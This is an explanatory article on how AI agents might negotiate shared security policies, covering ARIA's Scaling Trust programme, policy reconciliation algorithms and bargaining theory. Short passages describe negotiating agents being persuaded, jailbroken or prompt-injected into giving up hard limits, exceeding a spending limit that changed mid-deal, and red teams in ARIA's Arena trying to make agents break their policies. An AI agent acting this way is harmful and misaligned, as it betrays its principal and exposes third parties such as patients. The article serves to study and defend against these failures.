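# How AI agents negotiate shared security policies: incentives, communication and verification

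## What AI agents negotiate when they negotiate security

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act. It plans a step, carries it out by sending a message or calling a program, reads the result, and plans again. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When agents of different principals work together on something that involves data or computer systems, the principals will first want rules on who may see which data, what protects it, how long anyone may keep it, and how each side can tell whether the other complied. A security policy is a statement of what must, may and must not happen to data, systems and access. Each principal usually has one already, written down or not, and the two seldom match. The counterparty is the other side in the negotiation, which may have different goals and may be hostile.

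Lawyers and security staff negotiate security policies today. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research, would like AI agents to do it. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the second version of the thesis for its programme of the same name, defines negotiation as turning individual security policies into one shared policy that all parties accept for their joint work.

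Negotiation is the second of four steps. In the first, the agent questions its principal until vague wishes become a security policy. In the third, a component that ARIA calls the security reasoner turns the shared policy into a working protocol, which may mean choosing the cryptography and writing the code. The fourth step reports back to the principal on what happened. ARIA offers this split as a convenient abstraction and expects some builders to merge the steps. The order still matters because an agent can only defend a policy that the first step captured properly, and the agreement has no force until the later steps are carried out.

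About negotiation itself ARIA mostly has questions:

- How far can an agent reason about incentives?
- Which interfaces make communication between agents secure?
- Can two agents safely use natural language, or should something constrain what they send?
- Can an agent convince others, and can it securely evaluate what they do?
- How do agents optimise jointly when each has its own utility function, that is, its own measure of how good an outcome is?

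The list mixes game theory with security engineering, and ARIA has shifted its emphasis between them. In the February 2026 version of the thesis, it dropped "AI Game Theory" as a core pillar of its research agenda and added a pillar on how agents might generate, negotiate and verify security protocols. Under the new pillar, it hopes to fund, among other things, a theory of security negotiation between agents.

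### A clinic and a research laboratory

ARIA gives health data as one example. Sharing it privately now takes custom legal agreements and specialist cryptographic tools that clinics and small research teams, unlike large pharmaceutical companies, cannot afford. ARIA hopes that agents could set up such an exchange in seconds instead of days. For instance, a clinic might hold patient records that a research laboratory wants to study. Each would send an agent with three demands.

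| Principal | Demand | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Records stay on the clinic's machines | Hard limit | The clinic promised this to its patients |
| Clinic | Current encryption | Hard limit | One outdated cipher can expose every record |
| Clinic | Deletion of study extracts after 30 days | Tradable preference | Sooner is safer, but no rule fixes the number |
| Laboratory | Access to individual records, not just averages | Tradable preference | It could manage with fewer fields per record |
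| Laboratory | 90 days' retention, so that a second team can replicate the result | Tradable preference | A quicker replication would need less time |
| Laboratory | No foreign software on its systems | Hard limit | Its security staff will not vouch for code they did not choose |

A hard limit is a requirement that an agent may not give up for any concession, whereas a tradable preference is one it may relax in return for something.

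The two sides can reach a deal without crossing any hard limit if each gives something up. The laboratory's researchers could log in to the clinic's machines and work there on individual records, with names and exact birth dates removed, and the clinic could keep the extract for 60 days. Computing whether any such policy exists from everyone's stated requirements is called policy reconciliation. The limits rule out foreign software on the laboratory's computers, so the clinic couldn't install a monitoring program there to confirm that nobody kept a copy. It would need other evidence, perhaps attestation, which is a signed hardware statement of which code is running.

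The labels in the table come from the principals and can't be inferred from the wording of the demands. If the patients had signed a form promising deletion after 30 days, that number would be a hard limit too, and the laboratory would have to fit its replication into a month. An agent whose instructions only say "30 days" has to guess whether the limit is hard. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, calls this kind of problem a specification-execution gap, in which the agent interprets an instruction at run time differently from how the principal meant it.

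### When a hard limit acquires a price

A negotiating agent's typical security failure is to mistake a hard limit for a preference it can trade away. A sound agent first rules out every policy that breaks a hard limit, then looks for the remaining policy that is most valuable to its principal. If the counterparty will accept none of the remaining policies, the agent walks away. ARIA similarly describes the negotiation engine it wants as one that maximises the agent's utility while respecting the security policy.

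An unsound agent treats the limit as one more term in the sum it maximises, subtracting a penalty w for giving up current encryption. However large w is, a large enough offer outweighs it. Suppose the clinic's agent values current encryption at 50 points. The laboratory has an old server that cannot run the newer cipher, so it offers a fee, early access to the results and a share of the credit, together worth 60. The agent agrees to the old cipher and reports a gain of 10. Its arithmetic is correct, but the clinic has lost the encryption it most wanted to keep. A dishonest counterparty could get the same result without giving anything up, because the agent would count false promises in the sum just as it counts real ones.

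Few language models calculate an explicit sum, but a model that has read both "encryption is very important to us" and "please reach an agreement" still has to balance the two, and it could give up encryption to get a deal. ARIA lists this problem under negotiation safety. Talking to outsiders exposes agents to new kinds of attack, including persuasion and jailbreaking (wording that gets a model to ignore its rules), and agents need guardrails that stop them from bargaining away their own policy. Prompt injection (outside text that a language model treats as an instruction) can also make an agent give up its policy, even when the other side has offered nothing in return.

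An agent can also exceed a limit because the limit changed after the agent checked it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a procurement agent with authority to spend $20,000. A few days into the negotiation, its principal realizes that the figure was a mistake and lowers it to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. They propose that the agent seek confirmation just before it commits. The clinic would want the same check, since a patient may withdraw consent during the negotiation.

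Marking a flexible preference as a hard limit also causes problems. If both principals had declared their retention periods hard, 30 days on one side and 90 on the other, no policy could have satisfied them both, and the study would not have happened. A principal who marks everything as a hard limit to be safe leaves the agent little to negotiate.

### How this differs from haggling over price

The commercial agents that Reid and colleagues describe negotiate mainly prices and supply terms. Pactum's agents bargain with suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's bargain with freight carriers, in both cases mostly with humans. Security does not fit well into such deals as a few extra terms.

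A buyer who overpays knows the size of the loss on the day of signing, but a clinic that accepts weak encryption may lose nothing for years, until somebody copies its files and reads them. As Reid and colleagues point out, an organisation cannot on its own reverse a transfer of data across its boundary, and the available remedies (cooperation, contractual disputes, the law) all run at human or legal speed. It also cannot control what the recipient's agent does with the data afterwards.

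The patients have no agent in the negotiation. A lax policy could suit both the clinic and the laboratory, with less work for one and faster results for the other, and agents that served them faithfully would then agree to it. Price collusion between selling agents similarly benefits the organisations that deploy them at consumers' expense. So the usual test of a good bargain, that both parties prefer it to no deal, is too weak here. The patients' interests count only if one of the principals includes them in its agent's instructions, most reliably as a hard limit.

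Breaches can also be hard to notice. A buyer can tell when goods fail to arrive, but the clinic can't observe the laboratory keeping a copy of some records past day 60, because the clinic's logs and monitoring cover only its own systems. ARIA likewise complains that anyone who shares sensitive data today has to trust the recipient to delete it. Even honest parties can breach an agreement if they understand its terms differently. The laboratory might take "deleted" to mean gone from the working folder, while the clinic takes it to mean gone from every backup.

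These are differences of degree, since many ordinary contracts also hide defects that surface late. Security negotiation seems distinctive in how little feedback the principal gets. The principal can find an overpayment in the accounts, but when an agent concedes a safeguard, the principal sees only a deal that closed on time. Training or choosing agents by the number of deals they close would therefore favour those that concede more readily.

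### One organisation's rules, or several

How much the agents must settle themselves depends on what already binds their principals. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can reach all of them. If the clinic and the laboratory were departments of one hospital group under a single management, that management could impose a retention period and inspect both departments for compliance, so negotiation between the agents would be convenient but not necessary.

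Under federated governance, several organisations each control their own agents but accept a common framework. The framework combines an agreement that binds the principals on matters such as liability and disputes with shared infrastructure such as message formats and identity systems. No participant can inspect or correct the whole system. The clinic and the laboratory would be in this tier if both had joined a research network with standing terms. If their agents had found each other online instead, they would be in what the report calls an open environment, which has no common framework and where the safest assumption is that any counterparty may be adversarial.

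An organisation can change tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers or suppliers stops being singular once one of them starts using an agent, because the system then includes an agent that someone else governs.

In the report's federated tier, the principals or a mediating platform set the framework, and the agents act within it. ARIA wants agents to go further and write the rules themselves, without intermediaries. Some organisations already want the kind of sharing that would result. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the interbank messaging network, 13 banks jointly improved their fraud detection by pooling patterns rather than customer data. The trial does not show whether agents could have arranged this. Agents that negotiate a shared security policy are, for now, mostly a research goal. From conversations with a selection of companies in mid-2026,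 Reid and colleagues concluded that organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design, even internally.

### ARIA's programme and its Arena

ARIA is spending £49.8m on that goal. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes a track for fundamental research, another for open-source tools, and a competition called the Arena. ARIA expects to concentrate its tools work on negotiation and the security reasoner. Its *Funded projects* page lists seven teams in the first group of toolmakers. One of them, Dovetail, led by Samuele Marro, works on the automated design of interaction protocols. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an earlier ARIA-funded project on whether agents that do not trust each other can design, negotiate and follow such protocols.

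ARIA intends to use the Arena to test which of these tools work. Its *Request for Proposal* (2026), which sought a partner to build the Arena for about £10m, describes the plan. Each agent in a challenge receives a task and a set of security policies, deals with other agents, and gets two scores: utility, for completing the task, and security, for respecting its policies. ARIA concedes that security could be counted as part of utility, since an insecure agent becomes less useful in the long run, but it wants to plot both on the same chart. An agent that never interacts with others would leak nothing but be useless. ARIA thinks most current systems resemble an agent that finishes every task but leaks information along the way. The clinic's agent could not win by refusing every proposal, which would score well only on security, or by trading away the encryption requirement, which would score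 well only on utility.

Some entrants will be red teams, whose only aim is to make another agent break its policy. They don't have to complete any task, so they have no stake in a deal, and an agent that relies on its counterparty wanting an agreement will do badly against them. One challenge under consideration would give agents points for finding the overlap between their private data sets and deduct points if any of them learned more than that. The clinic and the laboratory would face the same problem if they wanted to know which patients appear in both their files.

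This kind of scoring should catch a leak during a session, but it will have more trouble catching a clause that causes damage a year later, unless the designers include that damage in the challenge.

ARIA first planned to launch the Arena in October 2026, but its current programme page, *Scaling Trust*, gives early 2027. The plan also now has a larger physical component. ARIA is building a site in the UK with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, where agents will run organisations in a small economy. The agents will make payments, operate machines and sell real products, while red teams earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA has released an initial specification for comment. It said in March that it expected to refine the scoring with its partner and the contestants, so the two-number scheme may change before the first agents compete.

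## Combining separate security policies into one

Even if the clinic's agent and the laboratory's agent honestly disclose all their requirements, they still have to find out whether any policy satisfies both sets, a problem called policy reconciliation. If several policies do, the agents have to agree on one. In the early 2000s, computer scientists worked on both problems for organisations that wanted to connect their networks or pool data without weeks of meetings. Their methods are ordinary programs, so an agent could call one as a tool instead of reading two policies to judge whether they are compatible.

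### Intersecting lists of options

In the simplest method, each side lists what it would accept, and the agreement is drawn from the options on both lists. Computers do this when they set up an encrypted connection with Internet Key Exchange (IKE), a protocol common in virtual private networks. In an example from *RFC 7296* (Kaufman, 2014), the standard for IKE's second version, the computer that starts the exchange offers three encryption settings and two algorithms that detect tampering. The other computer must either pick one of each, which allows six combinations, or reject the offer with an error message. Grouping the options by type keeps the messages short. Four types with ten options each take 40 entries, whereas a list of every combination would take 10,000.

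An agent can express a hard limit by leaving an option off its list. If the clinic's agent never lists the outdated cipher, no valid reply can select it. If the agent lists the cipher for compatibility, it may well end up with it, since the intersection doesn't rank the options both sides accept. An attacker who can alter the lists may even push both sides to the weakest option they share, which is called a downgrade attack. Wouters (2015), in *how should a proposal (SA's crytpo suite) be selected*, quotes a fellow developer of Libreswan, an open-source IKE program, who had found next to nothing in the standard about which acceptable proposal to choose. Their code took the first match in the initiator's list, so the side that opened the exchange got its preference.

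Some terms don't need negotiating. In IKE's first version, the two computers agreed on how long an encryption key stays valid. In the second, each computer enforces its own limit, so the one with the shorter limit always requests the new keys. The clinic could treat retention the same way, because the study extract sits on its own machines and it can delete the files on day 30 whatever the laboratory wants. The laboratory's only leverage would then be to refuse the study.

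### Requirements that cut across each other

Separate lists don't work when a requirement links several choices. In *Methods and Limitations of Security Policy Reconciliation*, McDaniel and Prakash (2002) therefore wrote policies as logical statements in a language they called Ismene. Some statements are fixed, such as "use AES encryption". Others, called picks, require exactly one of several configurations (a mechanism and its settings). Reconciling policies means finding a set of configurations that makes every statement in every policy true. In their opening example, a company requires either triple DES or AES encryption for a conference call and admits only employees. Alice, an employee, wants AES and only her own team, so the call uses AES and admits only her team.

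That case is easy because Alice's statement about ciphers lines up with the company's. When picks overlap, even a single policy can be hard to satisfy. Take "one of a, b, c", "one of a, c, d" and "one of b, d, e". Choosing a and e satisfies all three, but every choice rules out options in other statements. McDaniel and Prakash proved the general problem NP-complete. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but the time needed to find one by any known method can, in the worst case, grow very rapidly with the size of the problem.

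They responded by allowing a configuration to appear in only one pick within a policy. With this restriction, a program can always reconcile two policies quickly. The two are the session policy S, a template from whoever runs the session (the clinic, for example), and the domain policy D, which contains a participant's requirements. Their worked example uses letters for configurations.

| Policy | Statements |
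|---|---|
| Session policy S | one of a, b, c; one of d, e, f; one of g, h, i; one of j, k, l |
| Domain policy D | f; one of d, e, b; one of h, k; one of g, j |

1. Merge configurations that are interchangeable. Here d and e appear side by side in both policies, so wherever one would do, so would the other. The program can treat them as one item and restore the choice at the end, though this example works without the step.
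2. Delete every configuration that only one of the policies mentions. This removes a, c, i and l, and S shrinks to "b; one of d, e, f; one of g, h; one of j, k". If the step had emptied a statement in D, reconciliation would have failed, because S would allow nothing that D needs there. An emptied statement in S just drops out, since D gives no guidance on it.
3. Settle the forced choices. S now leaves only b in its opening statement, so b goes into the result, which also satisfies "one of d, e, b" in D. D insists on f, which satisfies "one of d, e, f" in S.
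4. Draw what remains as a graph. The four remaining statements (gh and jk from S, hk and gj from D) become points, and each configuration becomes a line between the two points that contain it. For instance, h connects gh with hk. The lines form a square. The program now needs a set of lines that touches every point exactly once, and h and j do so.

The combined policy is b, f, h and j. Lines g and k would have worked equally well in place of h and j, so b, f, g and k is also a valid policy. Efficient algorithms for the last step have existed for decades and work on graphs of any size.

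### Adding a third policy

The graph represents each configuration as a line, which works only if the configuration appears in at most two statements, one per policy. With a third policy, a configuration may appear in three statements, so its line would have to connect three points. The fast graph algorithms then no longer apply, and McDaniel and Prakash show that the problem becomes intractable again in the worst case.

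One shortcut is to reconcile the policies one at a time, feeding each result into the next round. This is fast, but the outcome can depend on the order. In an example adapted from theirs, a clinic is happy for either itself or a laboratory to keep the access log, and for either to issue the researchers' logins. The clinic's insurer wants a single organisation to do both jobs, so that it knows whom to hold liable. The university that houses the laboratory wants the laboratory to do both. Below, a and b stand for the clinic and the laboratory keeping the log, and c and d stand for the clinic and the laboratory issuing the logins.

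| Party | Statements |
|---|---|
| Clinic | one of a, b; one of c, d |
| Insurer | one of a, d; one of b, c |
| University | b; d |

The clinic and the insurer can agree on a and c, where the clinic does everything, or on b and d, where the laboratory does. If their agents settle on a and c before turning to the university, they find no agreement, because they have already passed over b and d, which all three would accept. Starting with the university would have led them to b and d. *Security Policy Reconciliation in Distributed Computing Environments* (Wang, Jha and colleagues, 2004) describes this one-at-a-time method as "sound but not complete", meaning that whatever it returns satisfies everyone, but it may reject policies that are compatible. Agents that negotiate in pairs and carry each deal to the next partner may miss compatible policies in the same way.

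One remedy is to keep every acceptable action and choose among them at the end. *Reconciling multiple IPsec and firewall policies* (Aura, Becker and colleagues, 2007) does this for rules about network traffic. Ordinary rules give one action for each kind of packet: let it through, drop it, or protect it with encryption. The paper's rules instead give the set of all acceptable actions, and reconciling policies means intersecting these sets, in any order. The combined policy can become very large. In the paper's most direct method, it starts with as many entries as the product of the numbers of rules in the original policies, so three policies of 100 rules each could produce a million entries.

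Their reason for using sets applies to any negotiating agent. A rule that drops certain packets may exist because those packets are dangerous, or only because nobody needs them. The rule looks the same in both cases, but another party could ask for the packets to go through only if they are harmless. A bare "30 days" in the clinic's instructions is ambiguous in the same way. When the sets do not overlap, there is a real conflict, and the algorithm can list exactly which packets caused it. Similarly, an agent that reported which clause had no overlap would be more useful to the clinic than one that reported only a failed negotiation.

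Another option is to leave out parties whose policies conflict with the rest. Finding the largest group of compatible policies is also NP-complete, and McDaniel and Prakash point out that this group might exclude someone indispensable, such as the source of the video in a video conference. They prefer to rank the policies, reconcile the important ones first and drop lower-ranked ones that don't fit. This works for parties who can stay out of the session, but not for the insurer if the clinic isn't allowed to run the study uninsured.

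### Whether the worst case matters

AI agents like these can probably combine their security policies without much difficulty. McDaniel and Prakash found that in the group applications they built, a pick (a statement that requires choosing one of several options) usually overlapped with at most one pick in each other policy, as when each policy has one statement about ciphers and one about key exchange. Such policies are easy to reconcile for any number of parties, and a quick scan can identify the exceptions.

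Software has also improved a great deal since 2002. A SAT solver looks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. This problem is NP-complete in general, yet modern solvers handle formulas with millions of variables, as *ConstraintLLM* (2025) notes in a review of the field. Nobody has fully explained why, and *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) calls this gap between theory and practice a puzzle of more than three decades.

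Access policies seem to be among the easier things to check automatically. Whalen reports in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* that Amazon checks customers' security policies in real time, while its large questions about code and hardware reach the limits of what solvers can do. According to *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, the solver cvc5 now answers about a billion queries a day at Amazon, including queries about access policies. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) proves that its algorithm has very high worst-case complexity but finds it efficient on real configurations.

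These systems analyse existing policies, and none reconciles the demands of rival organisations. But the logic is similar, and the clinic, the laboratory, the insurer and the university are unlikely to have more than a few dozen policy statements between them. A solver could consider all the statements at once, so their order would not matter. A hostile party might try to stall the process by submitting a deliberately complicated policy, but a time limit would prevent this.

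Checking a combined policy takes little computation, even when finding one takes a lot. In Ismene, one party, the initiator, reconciles the policies. The others have to trust it, but each can quickly test the result against its own policy before joining. Language-model agents could divide the work in the same way. A model might draft the shared policy by any method, and a short program would test the draft against the clinic's hard limits before the agent accepts it.

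Picks cover rules about mechanisms but not rules about who may do what. For the latter, Ismene requires a user to satisfy every party's rule, because if any one were enough, the most permissive party would undo everyone else's controls. This is safe but can become clumsy. If one policy demands a digital certificate and another a ticket from a login server, users must present both. Picks also don't catch a policy that satisfies everybody but is badly built, perhaps because each party assumed that someone else would ask for encryption. McDaniel and Prakash therefore let policy writers add assertions, for example that exactly one of three encryption methods must be active. Testing a finished policy against its assertions is quick, but proving in advance that no reconciliation could ever violate them is intractable in general.

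### Whose preference wins

Ismene treats all acceptable policies as equally good. Wang and colleagues wanted to record which ones the parties prefer, and also to avoid the worst-case running time. Their parties all start from a common schema, a branching diagram in which all the branches apply at some nodes and exactly one applies at others. A schema for encrypted connections might offer a choice between a pre-arranged key and IKE, with IKE requiring further choices of cipher, hash function and key-exchange method. Nobody has to specify a key-exchange method for a connection that doesn't use one. Each party's policy marks the branches it would accept. To reconcile any number of policies, the program works down from the top, keeping the branches that all of them accept, in time proportional to the total size of the policies.

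This speed comes from giving every choice its own place in the diagram. The insurer's rule that one organisation must do both jobs links two choices, so it can be stated only if the schema's designers included a node for it. Someone also has to write the schema and get everybody to adopt it, which is realistic within a research network with standing terms but much less so for agents that have just met online.

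A party may also rank the branches at each choice, completely or in part. If the parties are ranked, the program follows the top party's preferences and uses the others' only to break ties. If the parties are unranked, it follows only the preferences they all share. Wang and colleagues built this into Condor, which distributes computing jobs over many machines, and ranked the machine's owner above the user. Negotiating the policy took about 5% of total running time, or about 10% with input and output included.

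Preferences can make the order of reconciliation matter again. Aura and colleagues compare the final choice to an election with the policies as voters. Under some voting rules, merging two voters into one and then adding a third can produce a different winner than a single vote among all three. They suggest storing everyone's preferences and holding one election at the end.

Neither of Wang and colleagues' rules helps the clinic and the laboratory much. If the clinic ranks first as owner of the data, the extract lasts 30 days. If neither ranks first, the program has no basis for choosing a retention period, because the two share no preference about it. Neither rule produces the 60-day compromise, because an ordering shows that the laboratory prefers 90 days to 60 but not how much it would concede to get the extra 30 days.

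### Choosing by strength of preference

Gligor, Khurana and colleagues (2002) show in *On the Negotiation of Access Control Policies* how arbitrary the choice can be without such information. In their example, three airlines want to pool six types of route and agree to share as few individual routes as possible. This leaves two solutions, which differ only in whether the first or the second airline shares its transatlantic routes. All three airlines would accept either solution, so whichever of the first two makes the opening proposal can avoid sharing its transatlantic routes.

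Parties can't, in general, combine their policies just by each ranking all the outcomes. Gligor and colleagues cite Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for merging rankings can be efficient, keep any one party from dictating the result, and order each pair of outcomes without regard to how the parties rank the others. Even if the rule only has to pick a winner, a party can sometimes gain by lying about its ranking unless one party dictates the outcome. Gligor and colleagues conclude that the parties must at least put numbers on their preferences.

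Bharadwaj and Baras (2002), in *Negotiating Access Control Policies Between Autonomous Domains*, start with individual rationality, which means that no party accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than its outside option, what it would get without an agreement. This condition rules out some policies but usually leaves many. To select one, they use the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains over their outside options.

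Nash derived the product from a few conditions. The chosen deal must leave no party worse off than having no deal, it must treat identical parties identically, and no other deal may make everyone better off. Removing options that were not chosen must not change the result. The units of each party's scores must not matter either. If the laboratory multiplied all its scores by ten, every product would grow tenfold and the same deal would still have the highest product. This helps agents because the clinic and the laboratory never have to agree on a common scale for privacy and scientific value.

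Suppose their principals have scored nine possible policies, all of which keep the records on the clinic's machines under current encryption. Each cell in the table gives the clinic's gain over no deal, then the laboratory's, with the product in brackets. The scores are invented. "Reduced records" are individual records without names or exact birth dates.

| Access | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
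|---|---|---|---|
| Averages only | 10 and 2 (20) | 8 and 6 (48) | 5 and 9 (45) |
| Reduced records | 8 and 6 (48) | 6 and 10 (60) | 3 and 13 (39) |
| Full records | 3 and 8 (24) | 1 and 12 (12) | −2 and 15 (excluded) |

Full records for 90 days would leave the clinic worse off than no study, so individual rationality excludes it. Of the remaining options, reduced records for 60 days has the largest product.

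The agent must delete every policy that breaks a hard limit from either side before it multiplies any scores, because the scores don't show which policies do so. If the laboratory's offer of a fee for keeping its old cipher counted as a gain of 7 for the clinic and 11 for the laboratory, the product would be 77 and that deal would win despite breaking a hard limit.

The outside option also influences the result, even when nobody uses it. Suppose that another clinic offers the laboratory a study worth 8 points. Each of the laboratory's gains then falls by 8. The product for reduced records over 60 days drops to 6 × 2 = 12, while over 90 days it is 3 × 5 = 15, so the laboratory gets its 90 days. A false claim about another offer would have the same effect if the first clinic believed it.

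### When part of the group would rather leave

With three or more parties, a deal that leaves everyone better off than no deal can still fail, because some of them may do better in a smaller group. Bharadwaj and Baras show this with three intelligence agencies that consider sharing their sources. Each agency has some probability of compromising any source it knows about, and a compromised source is worthless. An agency that shares a source must share it with both of the others. A deal's value to an agency is the expected number of uncompromised sources the agency can access.

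Agency 1 has 7 sources and a compromise risk of 0.1. Agency 2 has 4 sources and a risk of 0.5, and agency 3 has 10 and a risk of 0.2. A source that agency 1 keeps to itself survives with probability 0.9. Once all three know about it, the probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. If agency *i* has *n* sources and shares *s* of them, and its own risk is *p*, then its value is

(*n* − *s*)(1 − *p*) + 0.36 × (all shared sources).

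Agency 1 therefore loses more per source by sharing than agency 2, whose sources were never very safe. Under individual rationality, agency 1 would contribute at most 40% of the pool, agency 3 at most 45%, and agency 2 at most 72%.

In the Nash solution, the agencies share 4, 4 and 5 sources. The pool of 13 is worth 13 × 0.36 = 4.68 to each of them. Agency 1 gives up 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 and gains 1.08. Agency 2 gives up 2 and gains 2.68, and agency 3 gives up 4 and gains 0.68. The product of the three gains is about 1.97. If agency 3 shared one more source, the other two would benefit, but its own gain would fall to 0.24 and the product to about 1.05.

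| | Value alone | Nash solution for all three | Pact between 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency 1 | 6.30 | 7.38 | 12.24 |
| Agency 2 | 2.00 | 4.68 | 2.00 |
| Agency 3 | 8.00 | 8.68 | 12.24 |

All three agencies do better than they would alone, but agencies 1 and 3 would do much better still by sharing everything with each other and nothing with agency 2. Each of their 17 sources would then survive with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so each agency would have an expected 12.24 sources.

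The core is the set of agreements that no group of members could improve on by leaving. In this example it is empty. To keep agencies 1 and 3 from leaving, an agreement has to give them at least 24.48 between them. But the most that all three together can reach, by sharing all 21 sources, is 3 × 21 × 0.36 = 22.68. Even if agency 2 took nothing, there would not be enough to go round. (Sharing everything would also give agency 3 only 7.56, less than it has alone.)

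Adding a member to a security agreement can leave the group worse off because each new member is another place for a leak, whereas in many models of cooperation a larger group can always do at least as well as its parts. For the others, the benefit of agency 2's four sources would outweigh the extra exposure only if agency 2's leak risk were below 4/21, or about 19%. The outcome also depends on the rule that a shared source goes to every member. If agencies 1 and 3 could share files with each other but not with agency 2, all three could remain in one agreement, so finer access rules can stabilise a group that would break up under coarser ones.

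When only the clinic and the laboratory are negotiating, the core adds little to individual rationality. It matters more when a second laboratory with careless security asks to join the study. The clinic and the first laboratory might be right to refuse, even if the second laboratory's analysts are excellent. Khurana and Gligor (2003) point out in *A Model for Access Negotiations in Dynamic Coalitions* that members must renegotiate whenever someone joins or leaves, because each change affects both what there is to share and who has access.

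The core can also contain too many possible deals to determine which one to choose. In Bharadwaj and Baras's other example, three internet providers can carry 3.5 megabits per second between two cities if they join their lines, and nothing gets through without the first provider. Many divisions of the capacity are in the core, including those given by the Nash solution and the Shapley value. The Nash solution splits the capacity equally, at about 1.17 each, since the full group fails if any provider refuses. The Shapley value, which divides it according to each member's average contribution to every possible group, gives the indispensable provider 1.42 and the others 1.17 and 0.92. Providers will favour whichever formula gives them more, so agents would have to negotiate which formula to use before they could compute a deal.

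### What the calculation takes for granted

In this example, everyone accepts exact figures for the agencies' compromise risks. Real organisations rarely have such figures, and small differences in them can change the answer. Agency 2 would be worth admitting on the terms above at a risk of 15%, but not at 25%. The clinic could hardly tell from a laboratory's paperwork whether its risk was 15% or 25%. It could avoid some of this guesswork by setting hard limits for the most dangerous risks, as it did with encryption, since a hard limit needs no probability.

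The product also has one factor for each negotiator but none for the patients. Better scores from the two principals would not correct this, so the patients' protection still has to be a hard limit.

Khurana and Gligor explicitly assume that the parties do not lie about the resources they own or the access policies they administer. Their model is meant for cooperative coalitions, such as airlines with a joint venture. An agent in an open environment cannot assume this, and the example of the invented rival clinic shows how a party might gain by lying. A party can also describe a tradable preference as a hard limit. If the laboratory declared that it needed at least 90 days, the 30-day and 60-day columns would disappear from the table, and the best remaining product would be 45, for averages over 90 days. The laboratory would gain 9 points instead of the 10 it would have gained by being honest.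 With somewhat different scores, it would have gained more by bluffing.

Finally, every party has to know the others' scores. Bharadwaj and Baras assume perfect knowledge and leave negotiation with partial knowledge to future research. Gligor and colleagues discuss the case in which some constraints stay private, but they can't say in advance whether an agreement exists in that case or which strategy is best. They conjecture that each party should open with an offer, make concessions while the others do the same, and stop negotiating if the others won't concede. Both principals could instead give their scores to a neutral program that returns only the chosen policy, but they would have to trust the program, and each would still have a reason to misreport its scores. Without such a program, an agent has to infer the other side's preferences from what the other side says and does.

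## Whether agents can reason about the other side's incentives

If the clinic's agent cannot see the laboratory's scores, it has to work out what the laboratory values, predict how it would respond to an offer, and use that knowledge to make offers that benefit the clinic. Researchers have tested language models on all three abilities, mainly by having them haggle over cars, job contracts and second-hand goods. The models are better at listing what the other side wants than at getting anything in return for it. An agent learns much of what it knows about the other side from that side's own statements, so it first needs some idea of which ones to believe.

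### When words deserve belief

Economists call messages cheap talk when they are free to send and nobody can check them. Such messages can still carry information if the two sides want similar things. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information they can carry.

Their model fits a clinic that overstates how sensitive its data are. The clinic knows the true sensitivity, *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the laboratory knows only that every value is equally likely. After receiving the clinic's message, the laboratory chooses a level of protection on the same scale. It wants that level to equal *t*, since unnecessary safeguards take time and money. The clinic wants *t* + *b*, a little more than the data need, because patients would blame it for a leak. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the chosen level and the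 level it wanted.

The clinic can't credibly report an exact number in this setting. If the laboratory believed whatever number the clinic reported, the clinic would add *b* to the true value. The laboratory would expect that and subtract *b*, which would give the clinic a reason to add more.

A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose *b* = 0.1 and the clinic says only "low" or "high", with the border at 0.3. The laboratory does best to pick the middle of the range it hears, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A clinic whose data sit exactly at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two words. Below the border the clinic prefers 0.15 and above it 0.65, so it never gains by lying.

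The same condition must hold at every border, so each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest range has length *x*, then *N* ranges fill the scale when *Nx* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1. Since *x* must be positive, the largest possible *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

| Clinic's bias *b* | Most ranges | Borders | Laboratory's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
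| 0 | no limit | none needed | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.3 | 1 | none | 0.083 |

At *b* = 0.3, the clinic's messages carry no information, because wherever the two sides put the border between "low" and "high", a clinic just below it would do better to say "high". Even with a small bias, the laboratory may ignore everything the clinic says, and then the clinic has no reason to choose its words carefully.

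The clinic is also worse off because of this. At *b* = 0.1, its average loss is 0.041. If it could prove how sensitive its data are, the laboratory would set the level to match that sensitivity exactly, and the clinic's loss would fall to 0.01. So a party inclined to exaggerate can still gain from making its claims checkable.

A real agent won't know *b*, but it can often tell in which direction the other side's statements are biased. In the example with two ranges, "low" narrows the sensitivity to a range of width 0.3 and "high" only to one of width 0.7, so the laboratory learns more when the clinic admits that some data are fairly harmless. A claim by the laboratory that 90 days' retention is a hard limit would also be cheap talk. An offer is better evidence because the other side can accept it, so if the laboratory proposes 60 days, it may be held to that.

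### Working out what the other side values

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set up negotiations in which they knew exactly what each agent wanted. Two agents settled five terms of a job offer or a supplier contract, with five options per term, and each had a table of points that the other couldn't see. The researchers ran 160 negotiations, then asked a language model 2,880 times to read a transcript and report what one side wanted.

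Reading as one of the negotiators, the model correctly named the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its estimate of the score at which the other side would walk away was off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100, an error large enough to misjudge whether a deal is possible. Its stated confidence averaged 0.54 when it was right and 0.52 when it was wrong, so a principal couldn't use it to filter out mistakes.

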